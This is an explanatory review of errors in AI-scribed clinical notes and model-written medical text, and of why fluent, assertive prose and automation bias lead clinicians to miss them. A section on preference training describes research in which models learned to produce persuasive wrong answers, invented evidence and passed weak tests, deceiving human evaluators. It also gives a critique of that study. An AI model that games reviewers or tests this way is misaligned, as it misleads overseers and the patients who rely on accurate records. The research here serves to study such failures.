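# Fluent Model-Written Clinical Text and the Errors Its Reviewers Miss

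## What clinicians are asked to check, and what errors the drafts contain

Health services now use large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, to write the first draft of many medical documents. A model can turn a recorded consultation into a visit note, prepare a reply to a patient's message, condense a hospital stay into a discharge summary, or answer a clinician's question about diagnosis and treatment. A clinician has to read the draft, correct it and take responsibility for it before it enters the record or reaches the patient. This arrangement depends on clinicians noticing mistakes, and much recent research is motivated by the concern that they often don't, because a model's wrong sentences read as smoothly as its right ones.

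That worry involves several ideas, and three terms help to separate them. Fluency is how easily a text reads because of its grammar, wording, order and layout. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Automation complacency is checking a machine's output less because it is usually right. A physician may sign a note with the wrong drug in it because the prose is smooth, because they trust the product too much, because they stopped looking closely after two hundred good notes, or because another patient is waiting.

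### The drafts and the two settings of review

Reviewers check different kinds of drafts against different sources. Visit notes are written by products called ambient scribes, which record the conversation, transcribe it and pass the transcript to a model that drafts the note. The clinician can compare the note with the recording or transcript, and with their own memory of the visit. A reply to a portal message, which a patient sends through a clinic's website or app, has to fit both the patient's question and the chart. A discharge summary draws on days or weeks of chart entries by many people, so the doctor who signs it may never have known some of the facts in it. When a draft gives advice, the reviewer has to use medical knowledge to judge whether a diagnosis or dose is right, because a transcript can't show that.

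Clinicians review model-written texts in two settings. The first is a rating study, in which they score texts on a form and no patient's care depends on their answers. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* is typical. Handoff notes pass a patient on to the next team, and raters scored notes by a model and by physicians from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, readability and correctness. For correctness, the model's notes averaged 4.52 and the physicians' notes 4.90. Each score is a rater's overall impression, so it doesn't show which statements are wrong or which errors the rater missed.

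In everyday practice, the reviewer sees one draft inside the record system and makes whatever changes seem necessary before signing or sending it. Reviewers don't fill out a form about errors, so researchers get only the difference between the draft and the final text.

Model-drafted replies to patients can perform quite differently in test settings and in live use. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of such replies from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages, and raters often judged the model's replies at least as good as clinicians' replies for information and clarity. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used.

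### Why the signature counts as the safety check

In British regulation, much depends on the clinician's signature. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides which products must meet the medical device rules. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter or discharge summary, falls outside those rules if its maker intends it only for documentation. The formal test is the product's intended purpose, but in every example the agency places outside the rules, a clinician reviews the output. One example that it does class as a device saves its text to the record and orders follow-up tests with no clinician involved.

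NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action. It also recommends that training reinforce practitioners' continuing responsibility to review and revise the output.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected to this division of labour on the grounds that scribes do more than transcribe, since they also interpret the conversation and select what is important enough to include. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training in assessing. Both objections suggest that reviewing a summary takes more than proofreading, because the reviewer also has to judge the choices made in it.

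The check can also fail. Fortune (2025) reported on a patient in the UK whose record acquired false details from an AI tool. Tools of that kind require a clinician to review the text before it enters the record, but the practice apparently did not correct the errors first. Patients seem aware of the risk. In polling of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text. Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, also heard from patients who had spotted errors that a professional had missed. Those accounts came from a self-selecting survey with 44 responses, so they show that this happens but not how often.

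### What can be wrong in a draft

A factual error is a statement that the source record or medical knowledge contradicts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give an example in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes. The clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg up to four times a day. This is half the specified maximum but still an ordinary dose, so nothing in the note looks wrong. Only the recording, the prescription or the clinician's memory would reveal the error.

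An AI scribe can reverse a finding by dropping one word. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard the opposite. Clinicians can catch this kind of error most reliably by opening the test result itself.

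An omission is important information missing from the text. In one consultation from the audit, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note contained the advice that followed from this diagnosis but no diagnosis. Reviewers can't find omissions by reading the draft alone. They have to start from the source record, or from memory, and check whether each fact appears in the draft, whereas checking a statement means starting from the draft and looking for support in the source record.

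A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a detail with no basis in the source record. The starkest examples come from telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. The clinician who made the call can catch this error by remembering that it was a call, but a colleague who opens the record a month later may not know that. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later team to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. A reviewer can tell from the transcript only that the entry has no support, and has to recall the true answer, find it in the chart or ask the patient again.

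Two further forms of error are hard to spot from the text alone. A plausible substitution puts a wrong item of the right type in the right place. Abbreviations can cause this. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a model that picks the wrong expansion still produces a well-formed sentence. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error, in which electrocardiogram results (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) were written up as echocardiogram results (an ultrasound scan). In the audit by Fox and colleagues, Cetraben, a moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, and a patient with itchy skin might well be prescribed either. The reviewer needs the test report or the prescription to detect such errors.

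Hardened uncertainty is an error in which a note states a guess or a plan as fact. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Clinicians had written the notes in that example, so the error did not begin with AI scribes, but they make it too. One draft recorded an electrocardiogram as performed in clinic when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two issued prescriptions. Remembering the gist of the visit is little help in catching these errors, because the draft still matches it. The reviewer needs the speaker's exact words, or has to check the ordering system to see whether the test took place.

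### How often errors occur

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes because one product wrote two notes per consultation. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 simulated US visits and 40 scripts that the team wrote, so none involved real patients. A model checked every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could at all defend doing so, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

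That left 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors after merging duplicates. They appeared in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error. The share ranged from 21.3% for one product to 42.3% for another, but the products received the consultations in different ways, and the team declines to rank them. Two of the three products recorded examinations that never happened, in a total of ten remote consultations. We can't calculate a rate because the total number of remote consultations in the set is unknown.

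Some of this may not carry over to a clinic. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and they often filled gaps with an invented name, sex or date. Without those findings the rate drops to 24.8%. The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI output. They showed clinicians samples of the findings, mixed with errors that the models had rejected. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two also judged all 13 rejected errors to be genuine. Either the models were stricter than a clinician would be, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever somebody flags for them.

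Taylor and colleagues counted errors in a live pilot. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short error form for 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these 356 notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is real information from the visit that did not belong in the note or that the scribe credited to the wrong person. Most errors were mild or moderate, but in 19 notes (5.3%) the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if it stayed in.

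The physicians in the pilot were volunteers, and most of them assessed fewer notes than the organisers had asked for. A bigger limitation is that the physicians whose vigilance is in question also counted the errors. If a physician overlooked a mistake, the note was counted as clean. The rates therefore include only the errors physicians noticed, and the true rates are probably higher. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to know in advance which errors the text contains, so some researchers plant them.

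*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counted errors sentence by sentence in 450 notes written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers, all employees of Tortus, a company that makes a scribe, tried 18 versions of the instructions and workflow around the model and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors checked each note for sentences that the transcript didn't support (hallucinations), then checked the transcript for relevant sentences that the note lacked (omissions). A senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). If nobody corrected them, 44% of the hallucinations could have changed diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

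### Why the rates disagree

A rate of 1.47% sounds far better than 31.3%, but most of that impression comes from the unit. A note in the study by Asgari and colleagues had about 29 sentences, so small chances add up. Dividing by the number of notes gives

191 ÷ 450 ≈ 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note

1,712 ÷ 450 ≈ 3.8 omitted sentences per note

These averages don't show what share of notes had an error, since a few bad notes may contain many of the errors. The versions also differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. One version, which broke the transcript into separate facts before writing, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. One of the best versions produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

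Studies also define these errors differently. Asgari and colleagues count a sentence as hallucinated if it denies something that the transcript establishes, and such negations made up about 30% of their total. The form that Taylor and colleagues used defines a hallucination as something nobody discussed, and an omission as anything the physician would have put in the note without the scribe. A physician who habitually writes long notes will therefore find more omissions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries, which is unsurprising when definitions vary this much.

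Strictness may matter most of all. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of their possible errors, from 115 notes, and compared the results under four standards of review:

| Standard of review | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model alone, told to reject wherever defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a tiebreak, as in the full audit | 10.3% | 27.8% |
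| Harsher model, told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row uses the same drafts. The last instruction is modelled on an informal read before signing, so it is closest to the editing setting, and under it almost every draft needs a correction. The full audit's 31.3% is better read as the share of notes with an error that remains after a determined attempt to explain it away.

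The strictness of a review also affects which errors appear most common. Omissions make up 23.1% of all errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier human audits they use for comparison. The lower share may reflect the review method rather than better scribes. The reviewing models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, because reviewers can check a transcript to see whether somebody said something, while whether a missing fact belonged in the note is open to argument. The share of notes containing an omission is similar in the audit (15.4%) and the Davis pilot (18%).

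These figures do not show that models write worse notes than clinicians. In Asgari and colleagues' study, notes that clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcript contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. The companion paper by Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one, though a concise note can leave things out for good reason. By contrast, a vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues, whose figures appear in the audit, reported hallucinations in 31% of scribe notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Healthwatch regards the question as unresolved, which is fair on this evidence.

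## Why confident, well-written text is judged more accurate

A reviewer can see at a glance that a draft is tidy, grammatical and sure of itself. To find out whether its paracetamol dose is right, the same reviewer has to open the transcript or the prescription. The usual explanation of why confident text passes review starts from that difference in cost:

1. Checking a fact takes time and effort, and a draft contains dozens of facts.
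2. Style costs nothing to observe, because readers take it in as they read.
3. Readers therefore let style stand in for accuracy, usually without deciding to. A smooth, firm sentence feels true, so they don't check it.
4. A good first impression spreads. Readers who find the opening competent expect the rest to be competent, and they look less closely for errors of any kind.

Psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to believe single sentences that are easier to process, and AI researchers have tested how the style of whole model-written texts affects people's judgments of them. Almost none of the participants were clinicians.

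### Ease of reading and belief

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) isolated its effect by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stand out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. Since the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, the ease of reading must have influenced their judgement.

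The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found in a meta-analysis of 70 studies that repeating a statement raises belief in it by about 0.49 standard deviations. Wording can also influence belief. The literature review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which readers judged rhymed sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones. Only five of the 30 experiments in that review related to health care.

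Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because, in everyday life, statements that are easy to process tend to be true. If so, different experience should teach people the opposite, and the effect did reverse after a learning phase that changed how ease and truth went together. What participants learned also carried over from one source of ease, colour contrast, to another, having seen the statement before. Trust in smooth text therefore looks more like a habit than a fixed limit of the mind, and a clinician who kept catching errors in smooth text might in principle lose it.

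On another account, ease of reading makes a statement more believable mainly when it is unexpected, for instance when a clearly printed statement follows several faint ones. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, call this the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis. If it is right, a clinician who reads only polished drafts should gain little extra reassurance from the polish of any one of them.

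The evidence that hard-to-read text makes readers more careful is weak, so there is little reason to think a harder font would make a reviewer more vigilant. Monteiro (2024) describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which such a font helped people notice the trick in misleading questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). But a related claim, that a hard-to-read font improves performance on logic puzzles, did not replicate in Many Labs 2, a large replication project by Klein and colleagues (2018). FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, against 0.64 in the original study. An attempt with 96 participants to reproduce a benefit of hard-to-read text for learning also failed.

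### Assertive wording and missed factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to rate whole texts written by models. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. The error rates of these 2023 models are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied style on purpose.

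To change the style, the researchers added an instruction that the raters never saw. One version told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for short, simple words, as if to a child, and a fourth asked for complex language and technical terms. Five models produced 1,500 outputs using these four versions and a plain one for comparison. One group of crowdworkers marked which types of error each output contained, another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third group rated how assertive and complex it was.

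Telling a model to sound confident may also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used the results as their best estimate of the true rate. The table gives their figures for factual errors, excluding responses that refused the task. The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate.

| Version of the text | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Authors found a factual error | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of authors' |
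|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors more than half as often as the authors did when the text was hesitant, but less than a tenth as often when it was assertive, even though the assertive text probably contained more of them. These figures compare overall rates and don't match individual errors, so they are only a rough guide to how many the crowdworkers caught.

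Crowdworkers also underreported statements that misrepresented information in the prompt, especially in assertive outputs. They marked such an error in 2.6% of assertive outputs, while the authors found one in 19.3%. For hesitant outputs, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Of the error types, this is the closest to what a reviewer looks for when checking a visit note against a transcript.

The authors' percentages appear to rest on only 50 to 60 outputs per version, so 24.6% and 12.5% would be roughly 14 and 6 texts. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own checks as not strictly unbiased. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the hidden instructions also changed the content. The uncertain version raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

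Readers can spot repetition without looking anything up, yet crowdworkers marked it in only 1.2% of assertive outputs, where the authors found it in 10.5%, and in 3.2% of complex outputs, where the authors found it in 15.2%. In plain text the gap was much smaller (3.2% and 5.1%). These are small numbers of texts, but a favourable impression that spreads to other judgements would explain the result better than the idea that readers skip whatever takes effort to check.

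A bad impression of one quality can also worsen judgments of another. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt, making them plainly irrelevant. Raters marked more factual errors in these responses, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Why factual errors barely move an overall score

The 900-output experiment also tested how much each kind of error lowers a text's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, and a different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression of this form:

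score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the score of an error-free text, each e is 1 if raters marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points that error subtracts from the score. The researchers used a lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so sets the weights of errors with little influence to exactly zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it far less. Raters marked factual errors in about 6% of the outputs and refusals in about 2%, so rarity doesn't explain why factual errors had less effect.

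Raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not cared much. The regression can't separate these possibilities. Raters who had just worked through the error checklist gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely, which hints that attention matters. The regression also covers only errors that at least one crowdworker noticed, and the second experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most errors.

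Assertiveness, by contrast, was closely related to overall quality in the second experiment, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may seem more assertive. Either way, a high overall score is weak evidence that the facts are right, which matters for clinical studies that ask doctors for similar scores.

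### How training on preferences could strengthen the effect

AI developers use judgements like these to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour assertive answers, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores, and training will then make the language model more assertive whether or not its answers are true.

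A slight preference can have a large effect. In the standard form of this training, the odds of the model giving answer A over answer B change as follows:

odds after training = odds before × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The term β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. If sounding certain adds 0.5 to an answer's reward and β is 4, training multiplies the odds of that answer over its rival by e², or about 7.4. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses β this way in a formal analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters reward for the wrong reasons.

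Length is the best-studied example. Raters prefer longer responses, so trained models write longer ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to length. The evidence on assertiveness is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same quality score. They call this preliminary because the two models differ in other ways and Cohere had also used preference scores in training.

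More recent work suggests that style may sway raters less than earlier studies implied. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares pairs of answers that isolate one stylistic feature at a time. The features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with the choices of people, so people, if anything, slightly disliked the features the models had learned to reward. Across the features tested, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Training can therefore exaggerate style well beyond what people want.

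Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For each question, 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. The researchers then compared the share of wrong answers that people accepted before and after training:

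| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. People didn't put in less effort either. Evaluators used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the wrong arguments became more persuasive. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments supported one answer throughout and used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

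Serious faults in the training weaken that result as evidence that ordinary preference training produces misleading prose. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never saw the passage that the question was about. The code also cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model in training couldn't have worked out the answer. A model in that position can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. When they repaired the setup that used general chatbot preferences and switched to a newer model, training no longer raised reward at the expense of accuracy, which rose from 49% to 72%.

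Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of Wen and colleagues' study, so it is still evidence that persuasive wrong arguments fool people who are short of time. It is poor evidence that normal training creates such arguments. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic, since human raters often lack the information or time to check. Their defense supports a narrower claim than their paper makes, which is that raters who don't open the source record will reward text for sounding well supported.

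### When style is a fair guide

Readers are sometimes right to trust good writing. In their experiment, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex outputs and 25.0% of the simple ones, so a reader who trusted technical language slightly more would have benefited. The difference is roughly 11 texts against 15, though, which could easily be chance. A model's confidence can also be informative. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a clear but biased relationship between the confidence that models state when researchers ask for it and the accuracy of their answers. But a clinical draft doesn't usually come with an explicit confidence rating.

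Whether smooth prose is worth anything as a cue depends on how often wrong statements are smooth too. Bayes' rule gives

odds of an error after reading = odds before × P(smooth if wrong) ÷ P(smooth if right)

If a tired doctor's correct sentences read smoothly 90% of the time and the wrong ones 60% of the time (invented figures, for illustration), a smooth sentence's odds of being wrong are a third lower, so smoothness is useful evidence of accuracy. If a model's wrong sentences read as smoothly as its correct ones, smoothness doesn't change the odds. Clinicians learned to read notes written by other clinicians, and the habit of trusting smooth writing may fail them on model-written drafts.

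Assertive text may be less accurate than hesitant text. In the sample checked for the study, about twice as many assertive outputs as hesitant ones contained factual errors. In clinical notes, the firm wording can itself be the error, as when a scribe turns "I think" into a definite diagnosis. A reader who takes firmness as a sign of accuracy will then be reassured by the mistake.

### Do clinicians respond in the same way?

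The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts on subjects they may have known nothing about. Clinicians have training, responsibility for a patient and often a memory of the visit. Their training should help them notice an absurd dose, but it won't tell them whether this patient reported an allergy. Once their memory of the visit has faded, they are not much better placed than the crowdworkers to check such details.

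In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but adds that none of the studies identified had tested this directly. Sánchez worked alone and selected studies for relevance rather than trying to find them all, so the review could have missed one that did. Still, there seems to be no published experiment that varies only the tone or layout of a draft for clinicians.

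Boutron and colleagues ran a randomised trial of "spin", wording that makes a result look better than it is, in the abstracts of medical papers. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, reports that clinical oncology researchers who read the spun versions judged the treatment more beneficial by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also tended to judge the trial described as less rigorous. So wording can sway expert readers about a treatment even while it makes them more suspicious of the study. This is only indirect evidence about fluent model-written text, because people wrote those abstracts and spin changes what a text emphasises as well as how it sounds.

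Other experiments varied what accompanied the advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compares advice with and without markings on the image, but the advice was always correct, so physicians had no errors to miss. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice less often when it included a citation.

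In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that suggests more authority than the clinical content deserves. They based the idea on ratings and interviews with seven physicians who assessed answers to diabetes questions, but they didn't vary the fluency of the answers. The physicians did notice problems. One noticed that an otherwise good answer played down the need to stop metformin, a diabetes drug, before a scan with contrast dye. Another objected that a balanced answer about ketogenic diets didn't warn patients with kidney disease against them. The physicians also gave one chatbot the highest marks for practical instructions while criticising its accuracy, so it seems unlikely that a single good impression shaped all their judgments. The study had no list of known errors, so we can't tell from it what the physicians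 missed.

### Causes other than the prose

People can accept the same errors for reasons unrelated to the prose. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether the label attributed it to an AI system or to a human. *Do as AI say* suggests anchoring as an explanation, in which the first diagnosis a doctor sees steers the search for evidence. Badly written advice could do that as well as elegant advice. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training made programs harder to read, with more tangled logic, yet people accepted more of the faulty ones because the programs passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

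Beliefs about who wrote a text can also change how readers judge it, even when the wording is the same. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 members of the public identical news comments under different labels and asked them to rate the logic from 1 to 5. Comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, and 2.40 with no label. These readers were more forgiving of supposed human authors, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Doctors using a product their hospital has approved may respond differently from lay readers of news comments, but a study that compares model text with clinician text still needs to hide or balance the source before it can attribute differences in ratings to the prose.

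The case that polished, confident prose makes reviewers miss errors therefore rests on small effects in single sentences and a large effect among crowdworkers reading general text. This evidence is enough to take the idea seriously for clinicians, but it doesn't show how many of their misses the prose explains. To measure that, researchers would have to plant the same error in polished and hesitant versions of the same clinical content, with the same label, source record and time limit. They would ask clinicians to correct the text and count how often the error survived in each version. Paired texts of this kind are feasible. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 participants compared human-written scientific findings with a model's rewording of the same claims and judged which version sounded more confident.

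## When physicians follow wrong advice from a model

Researchers have studied physicians' response to wrong advice more directly than their response to polished prose. In a typical experiment, they plant errors in the advice, or use cases with an established diagnosis, and count how often physicians accept a mistake. The advice is usually a diagnosis, much shorter than a visit note or discharge summary. But the physician, much like someone reviewing a draft, sees an answer already on the screen and must decide whether to keep it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, calls effective human review of AI content "an assumption that does not always hold true".

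### From cockpits to mammograms

Sánchez traces the idea of automation bias to research on human factors in aviation, and later researchers documented it in clinicians who used decision-support software. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultation, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people are less likely to look for other information, or to think hard about what they already have, when an automated cue is present.

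The bias can lead to two kinds of mistakes, which researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a false fire warning leads a pilot to shut down a healthy engine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no suggestion, as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because no warning sounded. "Omission" here means the person's failure to act, not information missing from a draft, though missing information can easily cause that failure.

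Doctors were acting on wrong computer suggestions long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, they gave unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Sánchez describes the usual benchmark, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. No real product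 is wrong as often as 12 times in 40, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Another study tested what happens when an AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many AI errors. But it compares the same readers with and without AI, which the mammography benchmark doesn't, so the drop is a more direct measure of harm.

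A visit note that leaves out the diagnosis resembles an unmarked cancer, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look for it.

The advice was a rating in one experiment and a mark on an image in the other. Neither involved prose, so automation bias doesn't require fluent language, though fluent language may add to it.

### What a trial of AI-trained physicians measured

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran the best-known trial with a language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half the physicians received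 the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group read it. According to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. The graders didn't know which group a physician belonged to.

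| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the physician's top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had the same unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the three with flawed advice would be about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score.

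It is tempting to read the gap as the damage done by wrong advice, but the control group wasn't working alone. It had good advice. Let C be the average score with correct advice, W the score with wrong advice and U the score that the same physicians would have reached unaided. Then

C − W = (C − U) + (U − W)

The first bracket is the help that physicians lose when the advice is bad, and the second is the harm that the bad advice causes. The trial measured C and W but had no group from which to estimate U. A physician who spotted and rejected every flawed recommendation would probably still have scored below the control group, because the controls had useful advice on those cases.

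The lost help could be large. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, describes an earlier trial by the same team in which 58 physicians with similar training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. That 28-point difference matches the gap on the flawed cases. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, lost help would explain the entire gap, and wrong advice would have left the physicians about where they would have been on their own. The two trials can't settle this, because physicians with correct advice scored 71% in one and 84.9% in the other, which suggests that the tasks differed in difficulty. Still, the 14-point result is compatible with very little active harm.

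The seminar notice *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the trial didn't include such a group.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

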